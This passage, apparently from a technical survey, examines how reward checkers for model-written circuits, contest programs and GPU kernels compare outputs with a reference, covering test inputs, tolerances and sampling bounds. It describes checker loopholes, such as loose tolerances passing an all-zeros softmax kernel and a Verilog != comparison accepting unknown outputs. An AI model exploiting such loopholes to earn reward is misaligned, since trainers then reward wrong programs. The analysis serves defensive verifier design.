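The miss rate varied greatly with the type of fault. The standard inputs missed only 8.7% of arithmetic faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. They missed 22.9% of boundary faults, which often affect only a partly filled block, and 27.8% of synchronisation faults, in which parallel threads fail to wait for each other. They missed 78.6% of precision faults, mainly because the resulting errors fall within the tolerance.

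Real kernels written by AI systems have similar problems. *KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 838 published kernels, of which 548 passed a test on five random inputs. A fuller set of tests, which varied the size, sign and sparsity of the inputs, found failures in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic in 136 of those 548, or about a quarter. Another 362 failed only in additional tests with 16-bit numbers, which most of their publishers had never promised to support. Even the count of 136 rests on *KernelMutate*'s assumption that every finite input value is permitted.

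Some bugs appear only when several input values are related in a specific way. For example, a kernel that handles ties wrongly may fail only when two equal numbers are in particular places, which rarely happens in random tensors. In *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026) looked for such bugs in 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed random testing and found that 600 were wrong.

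### What different inputs find, and what they cost

Uniform random inputs take almost no effort to produce, and they are hard to replace completely. Du and colleagues found 90 planted faults that only dense random inputs exposed. If an input consists mostly of zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong element will usually read another zero and still produce the right output. But drawing more uniform inputs doesn't test anything outside the chosen range and shape.

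Boundary values address part of this with little extra work. *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (Sarkar, 2026) compared seven strategies on ten kernels with planted bugs and 16 correct ones. Each strategy ran eight tests per kernel, and scores are percentages of those tests. Two of the strategies, which each used a single number format, both scored 74% on buggy kernels.

| Inputs | Failed tests, buggy kernels | Failed tests, correct kernels |
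|---|---:|---:|
| Regular lengths (128, 256, 512) | 64% | 0% |
| Mixture of regular and boundary lengths | 71% | 0% |
| Boundary lengths (1, 3, 7) | 78% | 0% |
| Ordinary values with some zeros, infinities and invalid numbers | 94% | 73% |
| Extreme values, including infinities and invalid numbers | 99% | 94% |

A checker that requires a kernel to pass every test rejects more buggy kernels than these percentages suggest. Sarkar's counts imply that each buggy kernel failed at least one of its eight boundary tests, so such a checker would have rejected all ten. When the tests used regular lengths, two buggy softmax kernels passed every test.

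But boundary lengths were worse at catching one bug, a missing division by √*D* in an attention kernel, where *D* is the length of one dimension. The kernel failed 50% of the mixed tests but only 25% of the boundary tests, probably because √*D* is close to 1 when *D* is small, so leaving out the division makes little difference. A sensible checker would include both small and ordinary sizes.

The high scores for extreme values are misleading because Sarkar's checker failed any kernel that returned an invalid number, even when the reference returned the same thing. This explains the false rejections, and it must also have inflated the scores on buggy kernels by an unknown amount. Large finite values can also cause false rejections, because they magnify rounding differences between correct kernels. When Du and colleagues reconstructed a published fuzzing method with a very wide range of values,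 it rejected correct kernels 107 times. They therefore discard any input on which a known-correct kernel fails. This precaution seems worth taking whenever the inputs are unusual.

Coverage-guided generation chooses new test inputs based on what earlier tests have exercised. For a circuit, a coverage report lists which lines and branches of the code have run, which signals have switched between 0 and 1, and which changes of state have occurred. In *CovR* (Abdelatty, Nouh and Reda, 2026), a language model writes a testbench, reads the report and adds inputs for whatever the tests haven't covered, for up to five rounds.

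Abdelatty and colleagues added this method to two existing verification systems. Average coverage rose by 18.95 percentage points, but the share of testbenches that caught all ten planted bugs in a design rose by only 1.19 points. The second measure may understate the improvement because it doesn't count testbenches that caught more bugs but not all ten. Still, coverage measures only whether code ran, and a wrong value inside a circuit goes unnoticed unless it affects an output that the checker compares.

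Coverage is also hard to use during training. A trainer can measure it once on the reference, but the resulting tests may miss a special case that exists only in a rollout. Repeating the whole loop for each rollout would require several model calls and simulations.

Language models can also propose inputs without coverage reports. Du and colleagues gave a model 30 tasks with 1,154 planted faults that the standard inputs had missed. When told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs, the model produced inputs that caught 42.9% of the faults, compared with 21.6% for random fuzzing. Giving it a list of common fault types, with advice on safe magnitudes, raised this to 61.0%, although the model also produced more sets of inputs with that prompt. Showing it examples of the actual faults was less effective, at 57.3%, apparently because it concentrated too much on those examples.

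This result is more encouraging than the 40% for DeepSeek-V3's Verilog testbenches, though the tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison. One plausible reason is that proposing inputs is easier than writing a whole testbench. In Du and colleagues' experiment, as in the contest pipeline, conventional code ran the tests and trusted programs produced the expected outputs.

Tests can also depend on the rollout's code. Li and colleagues scanned each kernel's source for places where particular faults could occur, then gave priority to tests that had exposed such faults before. This required 26.1% less testing than running their full set and flagged the same 692 kernels. However, for 16 of the kernels that had passed tests on five random inputs, it found only a 16-bit failure, whereas the full set had found a failure in ordinary arithmetic.

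Planted faults can help trainers choose test inputs as well as evaluate them. Du and colleagues recorded which inputs exposed which faults, then picked the best combination for each task. Two inputs per task caught 98.0% of the detectable faults, compared with 83.1% for the standard five. When they chose the inputs using half of the faults and tested them on the other half, the inputs caught 94.8%. The best pair was often one ordinary random input and one aimed at a particular weakness. The whole project took about 30 hours of GPU time. Trainers would need to do this work only once, and every later check would need fewer runs than the standard one.

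## Comparing the outputs

After both programs run, the checker needs a rule for deciding whether their outputs agree. For circuits and most contest problems, the rule can require an exact match, as long as it specifies when to compare the outputs and what to ignore. For GPU kernels, the rule needs a tolerance instead, and it's hard to decide how large that should be.

### Circuits

Zhu and colleagues compare the outputs after every clock change and calculate an error rate, the number of mismatches divided by the number of comparisons. A typical sequential module gets 200,000 comparisons, so a single mismatch gives a rate of 0.0005%. The rollout passes only if the rate is exactly zero.

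Requiring every output to match is strict, but the error rate is a poor measure of how wrong a circuit is. Suppose a timer should raise an alarm for one tick in every 500. A rollout that never raises the alarm is useless as a timer, yet it disagrees with the reference on only 0.2% of comparisons. Another circuit could have the right logic but disagree on most comparisons because its output is one tick late.

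Undefined values complicate the comparison. In a Verilog simulation, a wire can be 0, 1, x (unknown) or z (not driven). Memory usually starts as x and stays that way until a reset. *GI-RTL-Fuzz* (2026) runs the same module in several simulators to find simulator bugs, and it counts two identical unknown values as a match. If one simulator gives a 0 or 1 and another gives an unknown value, the paper puts the result in a separate category instead of calling it an error.

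A pass-or-fail reward has no separate category for unknown values, which Verilog writes as x. It seems reasonable to accept any output where the reference gives x, since the reference then doesn't define an answer, and to reject an x from the rollout where the reference gives 0 or 1. But a checker that counts mismatches using Verilog's ordinary "not equal" operator (`!=`) in an if-statement would pass a rollout whose output stays unknown for the whole simulation. The operator returns x when it compares x with 0 or 1, and the if-statement treats x as false, so the checker never counts a mismatch.

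Some outputs are also meaningful only in certain cycles. A divider may take many cycles to finish, and until it raises a "valid" signal, its result wires can hold any value. *DVBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that verify circuits, therefore compares a model-written reference with a trusted circuit only at valid observation points, and requires zero mismatches there for every random seed. In training, the checker must not rely on the rollout's own valid signal to choose these points, because it would then never check the outputs of a rollout that never raised the signal.

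The comparison also depends on when the outputs are read. *VHDLSuite* (2026), which covers another circuit language, describes model-written testbenches that read outputs on the wrong clock edge or contain wrong expected values. In one case, the only substantive change between two versions of a testbench was a corrected constant.

### Contest programs

Contest programs print text, and a character-by-character comparison would reject a correct program for printing an extra space at the end of a line. *CodeContests+* ignores such differences and provides ready-made checkers for common kinds of output, such as integers, decimals and yes/no answers.

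*CodeContests+* reports that about a quarter of the problems on the contest site Codeforces have several valid answers, so these problems need their own checkers. In the earlier example of the shortest route between two towns, the checker can confirm that the roads exist and connect the towns, add up their lengths, and accept any route as short as the reference's.

In *Solvita* (2026), a language model writes checkers that have no access to the reference's answer. If a problem has one right answer, the checker computes it by brute force. If there are several, it tests whether the output obeys the problem's constraints. But when a problem asks for the best answer, the checker also needs the optimal value, which brute force is too slow to find for large inputs.

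Model-written checkers can accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. *CodeContests+* found that most of their errors were rejections of correct answers, usually on problems with several valid ones. In *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), a model reviewed such checkers and mainly added stricter validity tests and more sensible error tolerances, which reduced false acceptances. *CodeHacker* (2026) prompts a model to construct either an invalid output that a checker accepts or a valid one that the checker rejects.

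*AutoCode* (2025) generates three candidate checkers and keeps the one that does best on 40 example outputs with expected verdicts. The same model writes the checkers and the expected verdicts, though, so a misreading of the problem could affect both.

### Rounding and tolerance

GPU kernels output arrays of floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant binary digits. The standard check compares each element *x* of the kernel's output with the matching element *y* of the reference's, and requires

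|x − y| ≤ atol + rtol·|y|.

The absolute tolerance, atol, is the same for every element, while the relative part grows with the size of the reference value. In KernelBench, both tolerances are 0.0001 for 32-bit numbers and 0.01 for 16-bit ones. With both at 0.01, an output can differ from a reference value of 100 by up to 1.01, and from a reference value of 0.001 by about 0.01, which is ten times that value.

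A correct kernel's output can differ from the reference's because the computer rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. A simple program adds a list from left to right, while a GPU kernel splits the list among many threads, which add up their parts at the same time, and then combines the partial sums.

The error also grows with the length of the sum. One rounding changes a number by at most a fraction *u*, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ for ordinary 32-bit numbers and 0.004 for bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural networks. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) explains that the worst-case error for a sum of *n* terms is about *n·u* times the total of the terms' absolute values. This happens only if every rounding goes in the same direction. Usually some go up and some go down, so they partly cancel, and the typical error grows in proportion to √*n·u*.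 For a million 32-bit numbers, the worst case is about 6% of that total, but the typical error is about 0.006%.

That is close to KernelBench's 32-bit tolerance of 0.01%. *KernelBench-Verified* uses the same square-root argument to justify a tolerance ten times looser, because the stricter one rejects correct kernels on tasks with long sums. In training, those false rejections would occur mostly in the same few types of task.

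The rounding error depends on the size of the terms, but the result can be much smaller than the terms if they cancel. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and must add five numbers. The reference adds them from left to right. A correct kernel adds the middle three, then the first, then the last. A wrong kernel always returns 0.

| | 1000, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, −1000 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 |
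|---|---:|---:|
| Exact sum | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Reference | 0 | 0.9 |
| Correct kernel | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong kernel | 0 | 0 |

On the first list, the reference adds 0.4 to 1000 three times, rounding 1000.4 back to 1000 each time, then subtracts 1000 and returns 0. The correct kernel adds the middle numbers first, getting 1.2, then adds 1000, rounds 1001.2 to 1001, subtracts 1000 and returns 1. With both tolerances at 0.01 and a reference output of 0, the allowed difference is 0.01, so the checker rejects the correct kernel.

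Raising atol to 1 fixes this, but then the wrong kernel passes on both lists. It matches the reference exactly on the first, and on the second it is off by 0.9, within the allowed 1.009. A more precise reference wouldn't solve the problem, because it would return 1.2 for the first list and the correct kernel would still be off by 0.2.

Both kinds of mistake happen in practice. Shi describes a correct kernel that returned 0.00146484 where the accurate answer was about 0.00146491. The low-precision PyTorch reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so a comparison using PyTorch's default tolerances marked the kernel as incorrect.

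A loose tolerance can let wrong outputs pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) describes a KernelBench softmax task with rows of 393,216 elements. Since each row should add up to 1, the correct values are around 0.0000025, and an array of zeros passes with a tolerance of 0.01. One generated kernel passed after writing only 0.3% of its output, with a measured speedup of 283 times. Another passed even though it applied softmax separately to blocks of 1,024 elements, so each row added up to 384. Of the 60 tasks examined, an array of zeros would pass four with 16-bit numbers and two with 32-bit numbers.

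Agarwal and colleagues suggest dividing the error by the size of the whole output, checking how much of the output the kernel wrote, and testing known properties, such as softmax rows adding up to 1. Any one of these would have caught both kernels.

### Setting the tolerance

For some tasks, no single tolerance both accepts correct outputs and catches every bug. In *MKEvolve*, Yoo, Saha and colleagues (2026) planted bugs in two common parts of a language model, which they ran in bfloat16. For the attention block, a tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, and 0.01 missed two of the five bugs. For the other block, 0.01 rejected every correct output, while 0.1 accepted them but missed two of the six bugs and caught another in only five of 20 runs.

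Comparing intermediate results as well as the final output caught one more bug in each block, because later steps had been hiding the errors. This only works if the kernel exposes its intermediate results, which fast kernels often avoid storing by merging several steps.

In *Operator-Aware Mixed-Precision Tolerance Calibration for Tensor Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) sets the tolerance from measurements. For each operation and number format, Sarkar runs a correct kernel many times and records the largest error in each run. The tolerance is the 95th percentile of these errors, multiplied by 1.5 for safety. It was often far tighter than the hand-picked value. For 16-bit attention, it fell from 0.05 to about 0.00002.

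Sarkar tested this on seven kernels with planted bugs. Of 2,467 buggy runs, the checker caught 1,805 (73.2%) with the hand-picked tolerances and 2,034 (82.4%) with the measured ones. The checker also rejected 20 of 1,882 correct runs, up from none. Detection improved most for the softmax bug with wrong padding, rising from 28% to 66% in one kernel with 16-bit numbers.

False rejections would probably be more common in training than these 20 suggest, because Sarkar measured them on the same correct runs that set the tolerances, all on one type of GPU. A checker that requires a kernel to pass several runs is also more likely to reject a correct one. At 1.1% per run, requiring five independent passes would reject about 5% of correct kernels, although the 20 rejections were concentrated in a few operations.

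Shi applied the same percentile rule to kernels from three widely used libraries, and the rule rejected between 31% and 41% of later correct runs. Changes in the inputs probably explain much of this. In one normalisation kernel, the tolerance needed to accept every correct run was 20 times larger for rows with almost no variation than for ordinary random rows. On rows with almost no variation, the kernel divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies the rounding errors.

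A trainer, however, chooses the inputs and can calibrate the tolerances on the same kinds of inputs that the checker will use. In Shi's tests, the smallest tolerances that accepted every correct run on the main inputs caught 47 of 53 planted bugs in one library. But they rejected about half of the correct runs on rows with almost no variation, so a trainer who adds unusual inputs needs to calibrate again.

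Shi's method calculates a separate allowed error for every output element. It uses the input, the reference program and a "precision plan", which lists the number format for each step. It caught 116 of 124 planted bugs across the three libraries, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerance rules, and rejected none of 33,960 correct runs on either of two GPUs. A check typically took about 80 times as long as the kernel, but still only milliseconds. The precision plan is the main obstacle to using the method in training, because a policy may choose formats the trainer didn't expect. The task statement would therefore have to specify the formats.

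### Checks beyond the standard comparison

Some faults have little to do with the tolerance. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) built twelve checks based on *Kernel Contracts* (2026), which defines properties that a correct kernel should have. They applied ten of the checks to 2,638 machine-written kernels from the public training data for *Dr. Kernel*, all of which the source system had already accepted and timed. They found that 62.1% of the kernels broke at least one contract, and that 39.5% failed a check that needs no tolerance.

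The table gives the main checks, with failure rates among the kernels to which each one applied.

| Check | What the kernel must do | Failed |
|---|---|---:|
| NaN and infinity | Put them in the same places as the reference, with the same signs | 34.2% |
| Varied values | Handle zeros and very large or small numbers | 23.6% |
| Other shapes | Work when the input's dimensions change | 18.1% |
| Running total | Keep a 32-bit total when adding 16-bit numbers | 13.8% |
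| Precision | Give accurate results with 16-bit inputs | 11.3% |
| Repeatability | Return identical bytes in five runs on the same input | 4.9% |

For this check, Shah and Shrestha scatter infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of invalid operations such as 0/0) through the input and see where they appear in the output. A kernel can easily lose these values. For example, many GPU instructions for finding the larger of two numbers ignore a NaN, so a kernel that computes ReLU as the larger of *x* and 0 may turn a NaN into 0, while PyTorch returns NaN.

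This check accounts for most of the 39.5%, since 868 of the 1,043 kernels in that group failed it. Without this check, the group shrinks to 229 kernels, or 8.7%, and the share of kernels that broke any contract falls from 62.1% to 42.9%.

The headline figure therefore depends on whether a kernel must reproduce behaviour that its author may never have intended to support. Shah and Shrestha acknowledge this objection but reply that each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch module, so the module defines the required behaviour. If the module passes a NaN through and the replacement returns an ordinary number, it has changed the operation's behaviour, even if someone might prefer the change.

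They also argue that NaNs are useful warnings. While they were developing their own kernels, NaNs revealed two bugs, a numerical overflow and a drifting parameter. A kernel that replaced the NaNs with ordinary numbers would have let training continue on corrupted data.

This is a good reason to want kernels that preserve NaNs, but a kernel that loses them isn't necessarily broken for its task. Shah and Shrestha make a similar allowance when they exclude from the 39.5% a check on extremely small numbers, which GPUs often round to zero for speed, because a reader could call that rounding a convention instead of a defect. Including the check would raise the figure to 43.7%. As with other shapes, a trainer can settle the matter by stating in the task how the kernel should treat NaNs and infinities, and then testing it.

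Of the remaining 229 kernels, 126 gave different results on repeated runs, 62 failed to run, 25 reused their output memory, and 16 caused a GPU error. When a kernel reuses its output memory, a second call can overwrite the result of the first. One matrix-multiplication kernel's recorded speedup of about four times came from reusing memory in this way.

Even some of these may be acceptable. Shah and Shrestha say that problems with the software tools probably caused some of the 62 failures to run. A kernel can also give slightly different results between runs because its threads add floating-point numbers to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Kernel Contracts* allows a kernel to be declared as having no guarantee of repeatability. *RESOLVE* (2026), a system for validating kernels, requires repeatability anyway, because a difference between runs can reveal threads that fail to wait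 for each other. It found this kind of addition in only one of 100 kernels, so the rule should cause few false rejections.

Tightening the tolerance alone would miss most of these problems. KernelBench's older standard check, with a tolerance of 0.01, accepted 1,487 kernels that Shah and Shrestha's checks rejected, and rejected only 14 that theirs accepted. With the 32-bit tolerance tightened to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed KernelBench's check and failed theirs. But Shah and Shrestha examined 31 disputed kernels by hand and judged 16 broken outright, eight wrong only under a strict enough tolerance, and seven outside the scope of the checks.

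The failure rates also depend heavily on where the kernels come from. Shah and Shrestha tested another 213 accepted kernels, from the company Sakana AI. All of them failed at least one check, mostly because the kernels support only 32-bit numbers by design. Excluding the precision failures, 43 kernels (20.2%) still failed. Of those, 37 couldn't handle a different shape, and only one gave wrong values on the varied inputs.

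## What agreement on sampled inputs proves

How much a run with no mismatches proves depends on how often a wrong program would fail and which inputs were tested, assuming the reference is right, every test input is permitted, and the comparison rule makes no mistakes.

### What N clean tests show

A wrong program with failure rate θ matches the reference on one random input with probability 1 − θ. If the checker draws N inputs independently, the program passes all of them with probability

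(1 − θ)ᴺ.

To keep this probability below some small number δ, the checker needs

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − θ) ≈ ln(1/δ) / θ

tests. The approximation works because ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ when θ is small. For a 95% chance of catching the program, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the checker needs about 3/θ tests. A 99% chance takes about 4.6/θ.

The same calculation bounds a program's failure rate θ after a run with no failures. If θ were above 3/N, N tests would have revealed a failure with at least 95% probability. After 100,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.00003, or one failure in about 33,000 inputs.

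| Failure rate θ | Chance of passing 100,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.498 (the wrapping adder) | practically zero | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | practically zero | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0045% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 90% | 3 million |
| 1 in 2³² | 99.998% | 12.9 billion |

With 100,000 tests, the checker almost always catches a bug that affects one input in 10,000, but usually misses one that affects one input in a million. The last row shows the earlier example of a bug that only one 32-bit value triggers, which the checker has about a 2 in 100,000 chance of catching.

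Running more sampled tests is a poor way to catch that last bug. Zhu and colleagues' Verilog checker runs roughly 1.5 million tests per second on combinational modules, so 12.9 billion tests would take about 2.4 hours for a single rollout. If the 32-bit value is the module's only input, testing all 4.3 billion possible values would take 48 minutes and show whether the module matches the reference on every input.

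The two experiments on independently written programs fit the formula well. Knight and Leveson's 27 programs had each passed 200 random tests, which gives a bound of 1.5%, and each then failed less than 1% of a million further tests. In the repetition with coding agents, one program passed the 200 entry tests and then failed 10,469 times in a million. A program with that failure rate passes 200 random tests about 12% of the time, so one such case among 48 programs is unsurprising.

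Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, applied the same formula to systems such as flight control. They considered a required failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so θ must be below about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, one copy of the system would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing, and 10,000 copies running at once would take about 114 years to produce a failure, so testing can't establish that the system is this reliable. A training reward can work with a much weaker guarantee because an occasional mistake doesn't endanger lives.

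### When the tests are not independent

The formula requires each test to be drawn independently. In a sequential circuit, each tick depends on the state left by earlier ticks, so only a whole sequence run from reset counts as an independent test.

In the first stage of their check, Zhu and colleagues run 100 sequences of 500 ticks. For a bug that depends on a long history of inputs, this amounts to 100 tests, and the bound is 3% of sequences. A bug that appears in 1% of sequences would get through this stage 37% of the time. A bug that depends only on the current input has many more chances to appear, since every tick uses new random values. The effective number of tests therefore ranges from 100 to 50,000, depending on the bug.

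Some bugs can't appear in the sampled sequences, like the one in the earlier timer, which never went off within 500 ticks. If a counter should return to zero at cycle 1,024 and the rollout gets this wrong, its failure rate per sequence is exactly zero, so it would pass even a million 500-tick sequences. One sequence of 1,100 ticks would find the bug, as long as the counter advances on every tick.

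A trainer could divide the same 50,000 ticks into ten sequences of 5,000. Longer sequences reach deeper states, but they reset the circuit less often, and if it locks up until the next reset, the rest of the sequence is wasted. A mixture of lengths seems sensible. No practical sequence is long enough to reach the end of a 32-bit counter, which takes 4.3 billion ticks. An engineer would normally start the simulation with the counter near its limit, but that is hard to automate here because the rollout may store its count differently from the reference.

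Rare input sequences cause a similar problem. If a module has to recognise four particular bytes in a row, a random sequence has a 1 in 2³² chance of producing them at any given point. They would appear in about one of every 86,000 runs of the whole first stage.

These limits may help explain why 35% of the bugs planted in sequential modules escaped detection. If all 200,000 comparisons were independent, a bug would have more than a 5% chance of escaping only if it affected fewer than one in 67,000 comparisons. It's unlikely that so many planted bugs were that rare, unless they were in states the sequences seldom reached or were edits that never changed the output.

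### Test inputs and inputs in use

The bound also applies only to the distribution the tests came from. If the trainer tests the wrapping adder only on numbers below 128, running more tests can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero, but the adder still fails on half of all byte pairs.

*Release Testing for Probable Correctness* (Hamlet, 1985) discussed this problem for software releases. By the formula above, 45 tests without a failure give 90% confidence that a program works at least 95% of the time, but only if the tests follow the "operational distribution", meaning each input is as likely in testing as in actual use. Uniform random inputs rarely follow this distribution. For example, real radar signals have a structure that almost no random signal shares.

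Hamlet also pointed out that random inputs can test the inner parts of a program very unevenly. Even when the inputs to the whole program are evenly spread, an inner routine may receive the same value every time, and more tests then reveal nothing new about that routine. Hamlet compared this to drawing balls from an urn with a magnet. If the urn holds polished steel and brass balls, every ball drawn will be silver-coloured, because the magnet can't pick up brass.

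A trainer often has no operational distribution of inputs to match. Nobody knows what inputs a module scraped from GitHub would receive in use, and the trained model's users will ask for other programs anyway. In choosing the test inputs, the trainer therefore decides which mistakes the reward should penalize.

*Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (Hamlet and Taylor, 1990) distinguishes tests that look for failures, which should use peculiar inputs, from tests that measure reliability, which should use typical ones. A clean run on infinities and boundary lengths is good evidence that certain bugs are absent, but it doesn't show how often the program fails in ordinary use. A checker can include both kinds of test, as long as the trainer calculates the bound on the failure rate from the random tests alone.

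### The case for random testing

Random testing is practical only when something, called an oracle, can supply the right answer for any input. In 1982, the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called a program "non-testable" if no oracle exists for it or if consulting one is impractical. One remedy Weyuker discussed was to write a second program independently and compare the results. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys this remedy and later ones.

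*Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) describes how the computer company Digital compared C compilers at scale. A generator produced C programs, and several compilers processed each one. If one compiler crashed or its output differed from the others', the engineers had a possible bug to examine. Strings of random characters rarely got past a compiler's first stage, so McKeeman defined seven levels of input quality, ending with programs that run and print useful results. Even low levels exposed mistakes. One compiler rejected the valid expression `1==1==1`, and another crashed on the number `1E1000`.

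McKeeman's engineers kept the tests that produced disagreements and threw away the rest. Any bug they missed stayed in the compiler, but the method was still worthwhile because of the bugs they found. In reinforcement learning, the trainer rewards agreement, which is weaker evidence. Even a thousand agreements only limit how often a program is likely to differ from the reference, whereas one disagreement proves that it does. When the tests miss a bug, the trainer also rewards a wrong program.

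Partition testing, an alternative to random testing, divides the inputs into classes, such as sums that overflow and sums that don't, and tests each class. In 1984, Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared the two methods and found them almost equally good, under assumptions that seemed to favour partitions. Hamlet and Taylor confirmed and extended this result. They found partitions more valuable when the classes focus narrowly on expected failures and failures are fairly likely. A class is useful when its members tend to fail together, because testing one of them is then nearly as good as testing them all. Drawing such classes requires a good idea of where the bugs are.

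Random inputs also take very little effort to generate. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* examines how long a systematic method can spend on each test before it becomes less efficient than random testing. If devising one directed test takes as long as running 1,000 random ones, the directed test has to be roughly 1,000 times as likely to expose a rare bug to be as efficient. *An Effective Test Strategy* (1985), a report from the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, describes comparing programs with simulations on random sequences. It concludes, from a practitioner's personal experience and not a controlled comparison, that the finished programs were about as free of bugs as formal verification would have made them.

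There is a strong argument for including random tests in training, because they can be written without predicting the policy's mistakes, which may change as it learns. But programmers have long known to expect mistakes around overflow, resets and partly filled blocks, so a partition based on these meets Hamlet and Taylor's conditions. Using both kinds of test also fits the finding by Du and colleagues that the best pair of inputs for a GPU kernel was often one random input and one directed one.

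### How many accepted programs are wrong

A test that catches 95% of wrong programs doesn't make an accepted program 95% likely to be correct. Hamlet wanted a theory that gives the probability of correctness directly, without an operational distribution, and based one on a sampling theorem by Leslie Valiant. But the calculation assumes a minimum chance of success on each draw. For 99% probability of correctness, that minimum is in effect 1%, so a program that fails on one input in a million can easily pass.

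The probability that an accepted program is correct depends on how many of the policy's programs were correct before testing. Let *c* be the share of rollouts that are correct, and *f* the share of wrong rollouts that the checker accepts. If the checker never rejects a correct program, the share of accepted programs that are wrong is

(1 − c)f / (c + (1 − c)f).

Suppose 5% of 1,000 rollouts on a hard task are correct, and the checker catches 95% of wrong programs. All 50 correct rollouts pass, as do an average of 47.5 of the 950 wrong ones. About 49% of the rewarded programs are therefore wrong.

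| Rollouts that are correct | Wrong share if f = 5% | Wrong share if f = 1% | Wrong share if f = 0.1% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 16.7% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 48.7% | 16.0% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 83.2% | 49.7% | 9.0% |

Hard tasks are the most vulnerable to false acceptances because the policy writes few correct programs for them and many wrong ones, any of which might be accepted. If the policy can't solve a task at all, every reward it gets on that task is for a wrong program. To keep wrong programs below 5% of those accepted, a checker can accept 5% of wrong programs when half the rollouts are correct, but only 0.28% when 5% are correct and 0.05% when 1% are. False rejections increase the share of wrong programs further by removing correct ones from the accepted group.

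Trainers often make this problem worse by choosing difficult tasks. Zhu and colleagues removed tasks that their policy solved in all five attempts. This was reasonable, because the policy had little left to learn from them, but the remaining tasks had lower success rates. If wrong rollouts went undetected as often as the planted bugs did, then on a task with a 5% success rate, 87% of accepted programs would be wrong. The real figure is probably much lower, since many wrong rollouts fail obviously and the planted bugs were meant to be subtle. How such mistakes affect learning depends on how the update uses the rewards.

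More tests reduce *f* only up to a point, because *f* is the average of (1 − θ)ᴺ over all the wrong rollouts, and their failure rates can vary by orders of magnitude. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an earlier experiment in which engineers removed bugs from a program one at a time. The program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair, 11% after the second, 0.26% after the third, and 0.08% after the sixth.

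Suppose 90% of wrong rollouts fail on one input in ten, 9% fail on one in 10,000, and 1% fail on one in a billion. The checker accepts 9.9% of wrong rollouts with 100 tests, 1% with 100,000, and still 1% with ten million. After 100,000 tests, the only wrong programs left are ones that inputs from this distribution almost never expose, so the trainer needs different inputs.

### Where a few samples come close to proof

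A program can pass thousands of tests and still have a bug, because θ can be extremely small. But for some kinds of computation, mathematicians have shown that if two programs differ at all, they differ on a large share of inputs. In those cases θ can't be small, and a few random tests will almost certainly reveal the difference.

#### Polynomials

A nonzero polynomial in one variable, such as x³ − 2x + 1, equals zero at no more points than its degree, which is its highest power. Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* therefore agree at no more than *d* points, because their difference also has degree at most *d*. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma extends this to any number of variables. If a tester draws a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a set of *s* values, two different polynomials agree with probability at most *d*/*s*. Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton published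 a version in 1978 as a remark on program testing.

To prove the lemma, we write the difference as a polynomial in the first variable, whose coefficients are polynomials in the others. Let *i* be the highest power of the first variable. The coefficient of that power has degree at most *d* − *i*, so by the lemma for fewer variables, it equals zero with probability at most (*d* − *i*)/*s*. If it isn't zero, at most *i* values of the first variable make the difference zero, which adds at most *i*/*s* to the probability. The two bounds add up to *d*/*s*.

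With a degree of 10 and a million possible values for each variable, a wrong polynomial passes one test with probability at most 1 in 100,000, and two tests with probability at most 1 in 10 billion. These bounds apply to every wrong polynomial, so they hold even if an adversary wrote the program, as long as the adversary couldn't predict the inputs.

The tester needs to know in advance that both programs compute polynomials and that their degree is small compared with *s*. The arithmetic must also be exact, and a product of non-zero numbers must never be zero. Ordinary 32-bit integers break this last condition because they wrap around at 2³². For example, the product of 32 input integers and 2³¹ is zero unless all 32 inputs are odd, which happens once in 4.3 billion draws. A program that wrongly added this term would pass almost any random test, even though the term's degree is only 32.

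Working modulo a prime number *p* avoids the problem. The possible values are the remainders 0 to *p* − 1, and every non-zero remainder has an inverse, so division works. Mathematicians call this system a finite field.

#### Matrix products

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check a matrix multiplication. Suppose a program returns C as the product of two *n* × *n* matrices A and B. The checker picks a vector *r* whose entries are randomly 0 or 1. It calculates B*r*, multiplies the result by A, and compares this with C*r*. The two vectors always match if C is correct, and match with probability at most one half if it's wrong.

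To see why, let D = AB − C, and suppose D has a nonzero entry *d* in column *j*. Changing the *j*-th entry of *r* from 0 to 1, with the other entries fixed, adds *d* to the element of D*r* in the same row as *d*. At most one of the two choices can make that element zero, so at least half of all vectors of 0s and 1s expose the error.

Twenty rounds reduce the chance of missing an error to less than one in a million. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, those rounds take about a billion multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recalculate the product the standard way.

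But Freivalds's method checks one product, not the program that produced it. Only the check is random, so a pass gives no information about other inputs, and a kernel could multiply these two matrices correctly and fail on the next pair. The guarantee also requires exact arithmetic, so with rounded numbers the trainer again has to choose a tolerance.

#### Programs that help to check themselves

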